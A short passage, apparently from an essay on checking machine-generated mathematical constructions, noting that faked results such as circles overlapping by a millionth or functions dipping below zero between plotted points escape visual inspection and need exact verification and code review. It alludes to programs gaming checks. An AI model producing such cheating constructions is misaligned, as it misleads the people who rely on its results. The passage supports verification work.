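Some cheats are easy to spot in a picture. A drawing of the supposed million points would show only three. But it would not reveal circles that overlap by a millionth of a unit, or a function that dips below zero between two plotted points. Finding those requires an exact check of the construction, and understanding how the program produced them requires reading the code.
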